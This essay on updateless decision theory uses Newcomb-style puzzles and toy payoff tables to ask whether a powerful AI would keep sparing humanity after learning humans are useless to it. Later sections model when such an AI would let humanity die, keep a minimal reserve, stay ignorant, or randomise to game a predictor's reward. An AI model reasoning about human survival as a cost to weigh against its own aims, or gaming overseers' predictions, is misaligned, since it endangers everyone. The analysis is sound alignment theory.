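# Would an updateless AI keep a policy of preserving humanity after learning that it no longer pays?

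## What does it mean for an agent to be updateless?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Most of the field assumes that the agent should go by the beliefs it holds when it chooses. Updateless decision theory, which a group of people interested in artificial intelligence developed online from 2009 onwards, drops that assumption. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its earlier beliefs, even after evidence has ruled out some of the possibilities that made the policy best.

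The difference could matter in a case from AI safety. Suppose an AI system can displace humanity and cares about humans only as far as they affect its other aims. At first it does not know whether humans will prove useful to it, or whether somebody will one day reward it for leaving them alone. Killing them is irreversible and waiting sacrifices fairly little, so it spares them. Later it learns that humans will not be useful, that nobody will reward it, and that it could serve its aims better by using their land and energy itself. If the AI looks only at what it can gain from now on, it has no reason to keep following its policy of sparing them. Whether it could have another kind of reason depends on how it makes decisions.

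### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, whereas "take the umbrella" is only an action. Under a preservation policy, the AI leaves humanity alive and does not take the resources humans need.

The agent compares policies using its prior, the probabilities it held before the relevant evidence arrived. The prior covers several ways things might turn out, called branches. Humans might be useful to the AI in one branch but not in another. A branch need not be a physically real world. Once a coin has landed tails, the heads branch may be only something that could have happened. A judgement made before the evidence arrives is *ex ante*, and one made afterwards is *ex post*. Sparing humanity may be a good bet ex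 ante and a pure loss ex post without contradiction, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if no fire occurs.

An updating agent revises its beliefs on new evidence and then picks the action that is best by the revised beliefs. Write $x$ for what it observes, $a$ for an action, $o$ for a possible outcome and $U(o)$ for how much the agent values that outcome. In the simplest version, it takes the action that maximises

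$$\sum_o P(o \mid x, a)\, U(o).$$

Because the probabilities are conditioned on the observation $x$, any outcome that $x$ excludes gets probability zero and drops out of the sum. In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher Gauthier (1994) described the everyday form of this reasoning, in which a person considers only how her life would go from then on because her actions cannot change how it went before them.

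An updateless agent does its sums earlier. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure down compactly. Let $f$ be a policy, $E$ a possible history of the world, and $M(f,E)$ the probability of that history if the agent implements $f$. The agent first computes, for every policy,

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and finds the policy $f^*$ with the highest value. When an observation $X$ arrives, it performs $f^*(X)$. The observation selects which line of the policy to carry out, and it never touches the probabilities by which the agent chose the policy. An agent that remembers $f^*$ need not calculate expected utilities ever again.

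Most of the time the two methods lead to the same behaviour, and it is easy to see why. Suppose that what the agent gets after each observation depends only on what it does after that observation, and that its policy has no effect on which observations it makes. Then the value of a policy splits into separate pieces:

$$EU(f) = \sum_x P(x)\, EU(f(x) \mid x).$$

Each piece contains one choice, so an agent gets the largest total by making the best choice given each observation, as an updating agent does. But the total can't be split this way if what the agent would do on seeing $x$ changes its chance of seeing $x$. Nor can it be split if the agent's payoff in one branch depends on what it does, or would do, in another, which is called cross-branch dependence. In either case, the best policy can include an action that looks like a mistake to anyone who has already seen the evidence.

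Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that whenever the two methods differ, the agent that chooses policies does better, because it can always adopt the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, while an agent that conditions on everything it sees cannot always imitate the policy-chooser. This is right if the agents are judged ex ante, before they observe anything. In a particular branch the policy-chooser can be worse off, and an AI that keeps sparing humans it knows to be useless would be in such a branch.

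### Four decision theories

Two puzzles help distinguish the main theories. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless.

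Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early formulation of it in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as taking the dependence of outcomes on options "to be causal rather than merely evidential". A causal agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because its choice can't affect whether the money is already there. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because smoking doesn't cause cancer in that case.

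Evidential decision theory goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in the 1960s. An evidential agent ranks each action by how good the news would be if it learned it had taken that action. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the opaque box, because people who do that are usually rich. In the smoking lesion problem, it refrains from smoking, although abstaining cannot remove the lesion.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because the predictor, in modelling the agent, has in effect run the same function, so the prediction depends on the function's output. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion involves no model of the agent and so doesn't depend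 on that output.

Updateless decision theory began in August 2009 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. It returns the Y with the best consequences across all the possible worlds that run S. Each world keeps the weight it had at the start, even if X seems to rule that world out.

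Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chose an output for the one input that had arrived. In a follow-up post, he switched to choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is the form McAllister wrote down. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. The boundary with functional decision theory is blurry because the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also selects policies, as they mention in a footnote. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can also build an updateless variant of causal decision theory. How an agent traces the consequences of its choice is therefore a separate issue from whether it updates its probabilities on the evidence before choosing. The second issue arises for the AI that has learned that humans are useless.

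### The hitchhiker who has already been rescued

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man stops the only other driver and promises a great reward for a lift home, where he keeps his money. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. He knows this and cannot lie convincingly, so the driver does not believe his promise and leaves him in the desert for the night.

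Parfit thought the man could not simply decide to keep his promise, even though doing so would make him much better off, because a man cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Parfit wanted to show that a person who never acts against his own interest can end up worse off for it. He did not think this refuted the view that rationality is self-interest, since a self-interested man in this position would have every reason to make himself trustworthy if he could.

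Decision theorists have since used the story as a test. AlephNeil's LessWrong explainer *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) assigns a value of 0 to staying in the desert, 10 to a ride home, and a loss of 1 to paying afterwards. An agent that conditions on having arrived compares 10 for refusing with 9 for paying, so it keeps its money. An agent that does not condition on having arrived compares the two policies from the start. It values paying at 9 and refusing at 0, because a driver who can predict the refusal never stops.

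The driver does not have to be infallible. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the traveller is dying, the driver wants $1,000, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can tell lies from honest promises 99% of the time. If her accuracy is the same for both, a traveller with the policy of paying has an expected loss of

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}990,$$

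and a traveller with the policy of refusing has an expected loss of $990,000. In the city, though, the choice is between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. A causal agent sees that paying will bring it no benefit. An evidential agent, which takes it as given that it has arrived, would count its own payment as news of a lost $1,000. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them behind. Functional and updateless agents pay.

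### The mugging that never pays off

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a harsher case. A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tells a person that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks them for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega can predict what a person would have done after tails even when the coin lands heads.

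After tails, paying looks absurd, since it costs $100 and nothing good follows. Before the toss, a person who would refuse can expect nothing from Omega in either branch, and a person who would pay can expect

$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950.$$

Anyone who heard about the game before the coin toss could make a precommitment, a step that makes a later choice impossible or unattractive. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay Omega. But his victim hears of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to precommit. Nesov also rules out some other reasons to pay. The deal will never be repeated, so the victim has no reputation to protect. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them, and the victim can't justify paying by supposing that a copy of him is collecting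 the money.

LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* records that causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. An updateless agent pays, and Dai's post shows why in a few lines of code. His program calls the agent's decision algorithm, S, in the tails branch to determine whether the agent hands over the money. In the heads branch, it runs a prediction of that same call to determine whether Omega pays out. (Dai swapped heads and tails; the labels here are Nesov's.) The agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay", the agent ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. S's single output determines both balances, at least if Omega predicts well enough. Seeing tails does not change the comparison, because the agent still includes the heads branch in the average.

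Whether an updateless agent pays Omega still depends on its prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent thinks beforehand that it will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise. Using Nesov's figures, a policy of paying is better only if $4{,}950(1-p) > 10{,}000p$, or $p$ is below about a third, so an updateless agent with a higher $p$ would refuse to pay Omega.

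The mugging and the hitchhiker's problem involve similar arithmetic, but the two agents are in different positions when the time comes to pay. The hitchhiker has already benefited. He is alive and in the city because the driver expected him to pay, and he owes the money in the same branch in which he was rescued. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes this order, benefit first and sacrifice second, part of the definition of the problem. The mugged agent has received nothing and knows that it never will, because the only benefit of being an agent that pays lies in a branch that the coin has ruled out.

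Intuitions about the hitchhiker may also be partly moral. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the case has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. Without that debt, many people would no longer be willing to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether paying is rational in either case, but a person could reasonably think it sensible for the hitchhiker to pay and mad for the mugged agent to do so.

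The AI that has learned that humans are useless looks more like the mugged agent than the hitchhiker, because its evidence has ruled out the branches in which sparing humans would have benefited it. It would resemble the hitchhiker only if humans had already helped it because they expected it to spare them.

### Updateless agents still use evidence

Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to what it sees. Dai's post illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent must state the probability of red, scoring more the closer its forecasts come to the truth. Dai's algorithm never revises a probability distribution. It looks for the policy, from histories of draws to forecasts, with the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. That policy is to state the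 fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the first forecast is 5/10, and later forecasts are 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two, and 0 once the last red ball has gone.

An ordinary Bayesian would give these same numbers. The forecast that the agent makes after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball. The other orders keep their original weight, but they add the same amount to the total whatever the forecast is, so the agent can ignore them when choosing this forecast.

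A policy can also prescribe an odd-looking action in one situation and an ordinary one in another. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she foresaw that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the small one. Functional decision theorists hold that an agent who sees both boxes full should leave the $1,000. A comment on the decision theorist Abram Demski's post *Coherent Care* gives the natural policy for both situations, which is to take only the large box if both are full and to take both boxes if the large one is empty. The predictor's rule concerns only what the agent would do on seeing both full, so a policy of taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty doesn't make her less likely to fill it.

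An updateless AI can also consider a policy of sparing humanity while it is unsure whether humans are useful and stopping once it learns they are not. The definition of an updateless agent allows this policy to be the best one. In counterfactual mugging, the similar policy of refusing to pay after tails loses because, when the coin lands heads, Omega pays only agents who would have paid after tails. Unconditional preservation wins only if something in the AI's situation likewise rewards it in one branch for being an agent that would spare humanity in the branch where humans turn out not to be useful.

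## Does the policy still say to preserve humanity once that stops paying?

The policy usually does not require the AI to preserve humanity once doing so no longer serves its goals. If nobody rewards the AI in one branch for what it would do in another, the policy that looked best at the start already includes a point at which to stop preserving humanity. An updateless AI will stop there, just as an updating AI would.

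Suppose the AI initially assigns probability 0.2 to humans being useful. Sparing useful humans adds 100 to its utility, and sparing useless ones adds nothing. Either way, it loses 5 by going without the land and energy they use. It will learn whether they are useful before it has to decide, and it loses nothing by waiting. With two possible observations and two possible actions, the AI has four possible policies.

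| Policy | Payoff if humans are useful (probability 0.2) | Payoff if humans are useless (probability 0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always preserve | 95 | −5 | 15 |
| Preserve only if useful | 95 | 0 | 19 |
| Preserve only if useless | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| Never preserve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always preserve" easily beats "never preserve", so an AI that compared only those two would choose it. But "preserve only if useful" is worth 4 more on average, because it avoids losing 5 in the 80% of cases where humans turn out to be useless.

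If an updateless AI adopts this best policy and then learns that humans are useless, the policy's instruction for that observation is not to preserve them. Humanity can therefore die even if the AI follows its earlier policy faithfully.

In practice, the AI will usually use up some amount $w$ of the 5 while it waits for the answer. "Preserve only if useful" is then worth $19 - 0.8w$, which is still more than 15 as long as $w$ is less than 5, meaning the AI can still save something by stopping.

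### Why the AI can usually treat each branch separately

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When the branches don't affect one another, a policy's value is a sum with one term for each observation. Write $P(x)$ for the prior probability that the AI will observe $x$, and $V(a,x)$ for what it can expect to get if it does $a$ after observing $x$, so that each term is $P(x)V(a,x)$. Suppose some line of the policy contains an action that is not the best one for its observation. Replacing that action with the best one raises one term and leaves all the other terms as they were, so the original policy can't have been the best. The best policy must therefore have the best action on every line, at least for observations with positive prior probability. (An observation with prior probability zero adds nothing to the sum whatever the AI does, so the argument doesn't apply to it.)

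An updating agent picks the same actions as the updateless one. Once it has seen $x$, it maximizes $V(a,x)$, while the updateless agent maximizes $P(x)V(a,x)$. Multiplying every action's value by the same positive number, $P(x)$, doesn't change which is highest. If two actions tie for highest, the agents may choose differently, but neither does worse.

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow compare choosing an action for each observation to choosing a tax regime for each US state. Suppose the government wants to maximise the nation's total net income. If it gives each state the regime that is best for that state, the total is at least as high as under any uniform regime. The comparison also suggests how the argument could fail. If people moved to Wyoming whenever Alabama raised its taxes, the government could no longer set Alabama's taxes by looking at Alabama alone.

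The argument needs several assumptions, and some of them matter more than others for the AI.

The AI's goals have to stay the same. An AI that used to value human company for its own sake might have an earlier policy of sparing useless humans. But that policy would conflict with its present aims because its goals had changed, even if it had learned nothing about whether humans are useful.

The AI's options also have to stay the same. If it has already handed control to a machine that protects humans and resists interference, it may be unable to stop preserving them when the policy calls for it, and would then spare them because it had no alternative.

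The AI also has to remember what it has learned. In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she can forget something she observed or did. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that such a player can choose the best action at every move and still not be following the strategy that was best ex ante, that is, before the game began. The two coincide for players with perfect recall and for a somewhat wider class of players. The strategy that is best ex ante is still stable, however, under both definitions of stability that *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers for forgetful players.

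An AI could preserve humanity because it forgot that humans are useless. Suppose it runs in separate sessions. One session learns that humans are useless, but the session that controls what happens to them can't access that finding. That session can't tell whether humans are useful, so it has to do the same thing in either case. Preserving them is worth 15 and not preserving them is worth 0, so it preserves them. An updating AI with the same gap in its memory would also preserve them.

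Finally, the AI has to value a policy by adding up the values of its branches, each weighted by its probability. Some people's preferences don't work like this. Ahmed and Salow discuss a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais, in which most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. Roughly, a small risk of getting nothing bothers people more when they could have had a sure thing, so how they value one branch depends on what the other branches contain. Some decision theorists consider these preferences rational.

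An AI with such preferences might sometimes have a reason in advance to follow a policy it would later want to abandon, even if nobody was predicting it, but it wouldn't have one here. The policy "preserve only if useful" gives the AI the same payoff as "always preserve" if humans are useful and a higher payoff if they are not. Any agent that prefers a higher payoff in each branch will therefore prefer "preserve only if useful", however risk-averse it is.

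### The reason to wait expires

An AI that intends to stop sparing useless humans may still have a strong reason to spare them for now, because it may soon learn something worth knowing.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility should never turn down free evidence before making a decision. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. The proof compares two quantities. An agent that has to choose immediately gets

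$$\max_a \sum_x P(x)\,V(a,x),$$

because it must take one action whatever the truth is. An agent that learns $x$ first can expect

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a V(a,x).$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, since an agent that picks the best action for each $x$ does at least as well in every case as one that must take the same action for every $x$. The second quantity is also the value of the best policy when the branches are separate. In the example, an AI that has to choose immediately can expect at most 15, and one that learns $x$ first can expect 19, so the information is worth 4.

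The value of information can determine whether the AI spares humans. Suppose the probability that they are useful is only 0.03. Sparing them for good without learning whether they are useful would be worth $3 - 5 = -2$, so an AI that had to choose immediately would not spare them. If it can wait and find out without using any resources, it can expect $0.03 \times 95 = 2.85$, so it waits. Economists call this benefit option value. It arises because an AI that waits can still kill humans later, whereas killing them now is irreversible. If waiting uses up some of the 5, the AI should still wait as long as it uses up less than about 2.9.

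In this case the AI spares humans because it has a question about them that it hasn't answered yet, even though it thinks they are probably useless and that sparing them permanently would be a bad bet.

This reason disappears once the AI has its answer. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms points out that an agent gains nothing from an experiment if it is already certain of the result, or if it would do the same thing whatever the result. An AI that is certain humans are useless has nothing left to learn about that, so it has no reason to keep its options open. Updatelessness doesn't help, because the AI gets option value from waiting for evidence only if its policy is to act on what it learns.

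Real evidence would seldom make the AI certain. Suppose it will learn nothing more, and the probability that humans are useful is $r$. Sparing them is worth $100r - 5$, so the AI should stop once $r$ is below 5%. If it expects more evidence soon, it may keep sparing them even when $r$ is 3% or 1%. Good's proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of some proposition, but Skyrms describes an extension by Paul Graves to agents whose evidence only makes a proposition more probable.

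One of the theorem's assumptions is that making the observation doesn't affect what the agent is trying to find out. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it's time to light the match, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. An AI that tried to find out whether it needs humans by doing without any would be making the same mistake.

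The agent must also be able to tell what its evidence is. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock face with sixty unmarked positions and a viewer who can judge the hand's position only to within one place either side. If the hand points at 53, her evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so her evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and likewise favours "odd" when the truth is "even". If she is offered bets on "odd" and "even" that cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win, she will buy the losing bet every time she looks. Judged beforehand, she would do better not to look, even though looking is free and nobody is trying to trick her. It is controversial whether evidence can behave like this.

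Ahmed and Salow conclude that the safer advice is to make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without losing anything. An agent can follow this advice without learning the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another. Similarly, an AI could set up an automatic process that protects humans while they are useful and stops protecting them afterwards.

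### What changes if another branch pays

In blackjack, the dealer follows fixed rules, so a player can decide how to play each hand without considering what she would have done with other cards. In poker, her opponents think about which hands she would bet on. If she bets only when her hand is strong, they will fold whenever she bets, and she will win very little with her strong hands. If she sometimes bluffs with a weak hand, she can win more with strong ones. Bluffing can therefore be part of her best policy even though it may lose money on the hand where she does it.

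*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a much simpler card game with the same feature. Alice receives a card that is either High or Low, and she may reveal it. Suppose she wants to hide high cards and would gain by revealing low ones. If she always reveals low cards, then refusing to reveal a card gives away that it is high. An updateless Alice can keep her high cards secret by also declining to show a low card, even when showing it would be better for her on that occasion. The game only requires that somebody can work out what her silence means, and nobody has to tell Alice a prediction of what she will do. The paper treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

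The AI needs something similar to have a reason to spare useless humans. Suppose that in the branch where humans are useful, somebody will give the AI a reward $G$ if they predict that it would also preserve humanity in the branch where humans are useless. This predictor might be the AI's makers, someone running a simulation, or another civilisation. Let $q$ be the probability that the prediction is correct, $p$ the prior probability that humans are useful, and $c$ what the AI loses by sparing them.

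An AI that always preserves will receive $G$ if humans are useful and the payer gets the prediction right, which adds $pqG$ to the value of its policy. An AI that preserves only if humans are useful will receive $G$ if humans are useful and the payer gets the prediction wrong, which adds $p(1-q)G$. The difference between the two is $pG(2q-1)$. On the other side, the AI that always preserves has to pay $c$ in the useless branch. So "always preserve" is the better of the two policies when

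$$p \times G \times (2q-1) > (1-p) \times c.$$

This is the binding condition. If it holds, an updateless AI will go on sparing humans after it has learned that they are useless.

If $G = 30$ and the other numbers in the example stay the same, "always preserve" is worth 21 when the payer predicts perfectly, and "preserve only if useful" is still worth 19. If the payer is right 90% of the time, "always preserve" is worth 20.4 and "preserve only if useful" is worth 19.6. Both are worth 20 at an accuracy of 5/6 (about 83%). Below that, the AI does better by planning to stop preserving humanity once it is no longer useful. If the payer is only guessing, "always preserve" is worth 18 and "preserve only if useful" is worth 22.

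Each quantity in the condition can be too small or too large for the policy to bind.

The reward, $G$, matters only relative to the cost, $c$. With perfect prediction, $G/c$ has to be greater than the odds against humans being useful. In the example, those odds are 4 to 1 and the cost is 5, so the reward has to be more than 20. With 90% accuracy it has to be more than 25, and with 60% accuracy more than 100.

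The prior probability $p$ matters because the AI collects the reward only in the branch where humans are useful. With $G = 30$ and perfect prediction, the AI keeps the policy only if $p$ is above 1/7. If $p$ were 0.01, the reward would have to be more than 99 times the loss from preserving humanity. So an AI that expected from the start that humans would almost certainly be useless has much less reason to preserve them than one that was surprised to learn it. An updating AI that has learned humans are useless would set $p$ to zero, and then no finite reward is big enough. The updateless AI keeps using 0.2, so it matters which earlier beliefs count as its prior.

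Accuracy, $q$, enters as $2q-1$ because an inaccurate payer rewards some AIs that would not preserve humanity, as well as failing to reward some that would. This assumes the payer is equally good at recognising both kinds of AI. If not, $2q-1$ should be replaced by the chance that the payer rewards an AI that would preserve humanity minus the chance that they reward one that would not. For example, a trusting payer might recognise 95% of the AIs that would preserve humanity but also mistake 60% of the others for preservers. The difference is then 0.35, so being a preserver gains the AI only $0.2 \times 30 \times 0.35 = 2.1$ in expectation, which is less than the 4 it gives up.

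Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI's programmers, who know how it works inside, might be able to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. With the numbers used here, 90% would be enough, but it would not be if the reward fell from 30 to 24.

A higher cost, $c$, makes the condition harder to meet. With a reward of 30 and perfect prediction, the policy still requires the AI to preserve humanity as long as $c$ is below 7.5. This might be a problem over long periods, since an AI that keeps finding better uses for land and energy gives up more and more by leaving them to humans. Unless the reward grew along with the cost, the condition would eventually fail.

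### What the payer has to know, and what the AI would rather not

In the useful branch, an AI that always preserves humanity and an AI that preserves it only if useful both spare humans, so the payer can't tell which kind it is dealing with by watching the AI there, however long it watches. The payer has to know what the AI would do if it learned that humans are useless, perhaps by reading its code or by running a copy that has been led to believe this.

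*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents such problems in diagrams with one node for the agent's decision and another for its policy. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the policy affects the payoff both through the decision and through the prediction. An agent that conditions on seeing the full box takes the prediction as fixed and ignores the policy's effect through it, while an agent that doesn't condition takes both effects into account. Refusing to condition makes no difference if the policy affects the payoff only through the decision, as in the first version of the AI's problem.

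Good's theorem can also fail when someone responds to predictions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) requires that the agent's actions not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and notes that more information can lower expected utility when they do. Skyrms gives an example for evidential agents. Before choosing in Newcomb's problem, the agent may look under the opaque box for free, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An evidential agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. That would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines to look.

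Causal agents can have the same trouble. In one case from the philosopher Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can look out of the window to check for rain, which doesn't affect the payoffs, before it chooses between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look and $2 in the white box if she did not. The agent initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and can expect $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which is worth only $0.50 in expectation by its earlier beliefs.

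An updating AI could face a similar choice about whether to study humans. Suppose the payer makes the prediction only after the AI has decided whether to find out if humans are useful. If the AI finds out, it will stop sparing them when they are useless. The payer will foresee this, so the AI can expect 19. If the AI arranges never to find out, it will spare them in both branches, because that is worth more to it than sparing them in neither. A payer that predicts perfectly will then pay it, so it can expect 21, which is 2 more than it would get with free and accurate information.

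This result depends on the presence of the payer. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two-player games, where being able to remember more can hurt a player, with single-player decision problems, where it cannot. An updateless AI would not need to stay ignorant, because it could learn that humans were useless, carry on as before, and still get 21.

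Even when the policy binds the AI, it requires only what the payer rewards. If the payer wants humans to live and keep the resources they need, the AI's best policy is to preserve humanity with those resources. But if a small population in a reserve would satisfy the payer, the AI would do better to keep only that, since it costs less and earns the same reward. The payer could also leave a loophole by paying any AI that is more likely than not to preserve humanity. The AI could then decide at random, with a 51% chance of preserving humanity, which would cut its expected cost from 4 to about 2.

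### The losing lottery ticket

An obvious objection is that sparing humans who are known to be useless looks like the same mistake as buying a lottery ticket you already know has lost. It would be silly to buy that ticket just because you would have wanted it if it had been a winner.

The complaint is right about an ordinary lottery, but an updateless agent wouldn't buy a ticket it knew had lost either. Suppose tickets cost $1, one in ten wins $50, and buyers can see whether a ticket has won before they pay. Buying every ticket earns an average of $4.00 per ticket offered, while buying only the winners earns $4.90. The seller offers the same tickets to everybody, so refusing the losing ones doesn't reduce a buyer's chances of being offered a winning one.

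A different seller offers winning tickets only to people who, he correctly predicts, would also have bought the losing ones. People who would buy only winners are never offered one, so their policy earns nothing. People who would buy any ticket still make $4.00 on average. They lose a dollar on nine tickets out of ten, but they wouldn't be offered the tenth if they were unwilling to buy the other nine.

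An AI that nobody is predicting is like a buyer dealing with the ordinary seller, and an AI for which the binding condition holds is like a buyer dealing with the other seller. Anyone who uses the lottery to argue against the second AI has to explain why it should reason as if it were dealing with the ordinary seller. Pointing out that the ticket is worthless isn't enough, because the buyer already knows that.

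An updateless agent does not commit the sunk cost fallacy, though some people also object that it does. The fallacy is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it, and the AI's past spending plays no part in the calculation. If it has used up 3 of its 5 when it learns that humans are useless, and nobody is predicting it, its best policy is to stop and save the remaining 2. If the binding condition holds, it should go on even if it has spent nothing so far.

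The remaining complaint is that the selective seller's customer hands over a dollar and gets nothing for it nine times out of ten. The AI that spares useless humans is in the same position, and so is the victim of the counterfactual mugging.

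## What would an agent that updates do, and can it bind itself?

An updating AI stops sparing humans once it learns that they are useless. The reward of 30 that an AI with a policy of sparing them gets in the other branch makes no difference to its choice. Causal and evidential agents both act this way, since in their standard forms they update before ranking their actions.

A causal AI and an evidential AI can disagree if the news leaves some doubt. Suppose the AI still thinks there is a 4% chance that humans are useful after all, and the payer predicts perfectly. A causal AI reasons that the payer has already made the prediction, so sparing humans can bring only the ordinary benefit of having them around, for an expected value of $0.04 \times 100 - 5 = -1$. An evidential AI also treats sparing them as evidence that the payer predicted it, so it adds the reward and gets $0.04 \times 130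 - 5 = 0.2$. The evidential AI therefore spares humans and the causal AI doesn't. With these numbers, they disagree only if the remaining chance is between about 3.8% and 5%, and below that range both stop sparing humans.

Either AI would also go on sparing humans if it expected to gain from this later. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI that dominates the solar system may expect to meet equally powerful agents from elsewhere, and that its treatment of life on Earth could show them what it cares about. If it sees a 10% chance of meeting agents whose trust would be worth 60 to it, the expected gain from sparing humans is 6, which exceeds the 5 it gives up by sparing them. This is an ordinary forward-looking reason, and the AI loses it if it learns that no such agents exist.

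### Why having intended to do it is not enough

People often treat having decided to do something as a reason to do it. The best-known test of this idea is Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she will be paid tomorrow morning, hours before the time to drink. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind.

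Most people would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But she can see that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. So she expects not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. She also can't plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, since that is just a plan not to drink.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, not commands that people can give themselves at will. The woman has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and a reason to intend can't replace a reason to drink. Similarly, he argues, nobody can believe that it is raining just because somebody has offered them money to believe it.

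An updating AI would have the same difficulty with a payer who could accurately read its plans. It would profit from intending to spare useless humans, but it can foresee that it will have no reason to spare them when the time comes. It therefore can't sincerely form the intention, and pretending won't help.

Even if the agent somehow formed the intention, it is hard to see what the intention would add later. *Rational self-commitment* illustrates the problem with a modern Ulysses who decides to go straight home, although he will pass a bar where his friends will invite him in. If he would have declined anyway, he didn't need to decide beforehand, and if he would have given in, the decision alone seems unlikely to explain why he now walks past. Similarly, an AI that has other reasons to spare humans doesn't need its earlier intention, and an AI with no other reasons has only the memory of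 having decided to spare them.

Some philosophers give plans more weight than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Michael Bratman holds that reason favours sticking to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and that planners should consider how they will see things at the end. This is good advice for someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement, since she will regret never starting. But it doesn't give an updating AI a reason to keep sparing humans, because learning that they are useless is the sort of problem that justifies reconsidering a plan, and the AI would later regret having spared them.

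### Plans that an agent will want to abandon

Economists have studied difficulties like the AI's since the 1950s. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and who cares less about satisfactions the further away they are. Suppose she cares half as much about tomorrow as about today, and 40% as much about the day after tomorrow as about today. Today, then, she cares 80% as much about the day after tomorrow as about tomorrow, and she plans her consumption accordingly. When tomorrow comes, she cares only 50% as much about the following day, so she consumes more than she had planned, even though nothing has surprised her.

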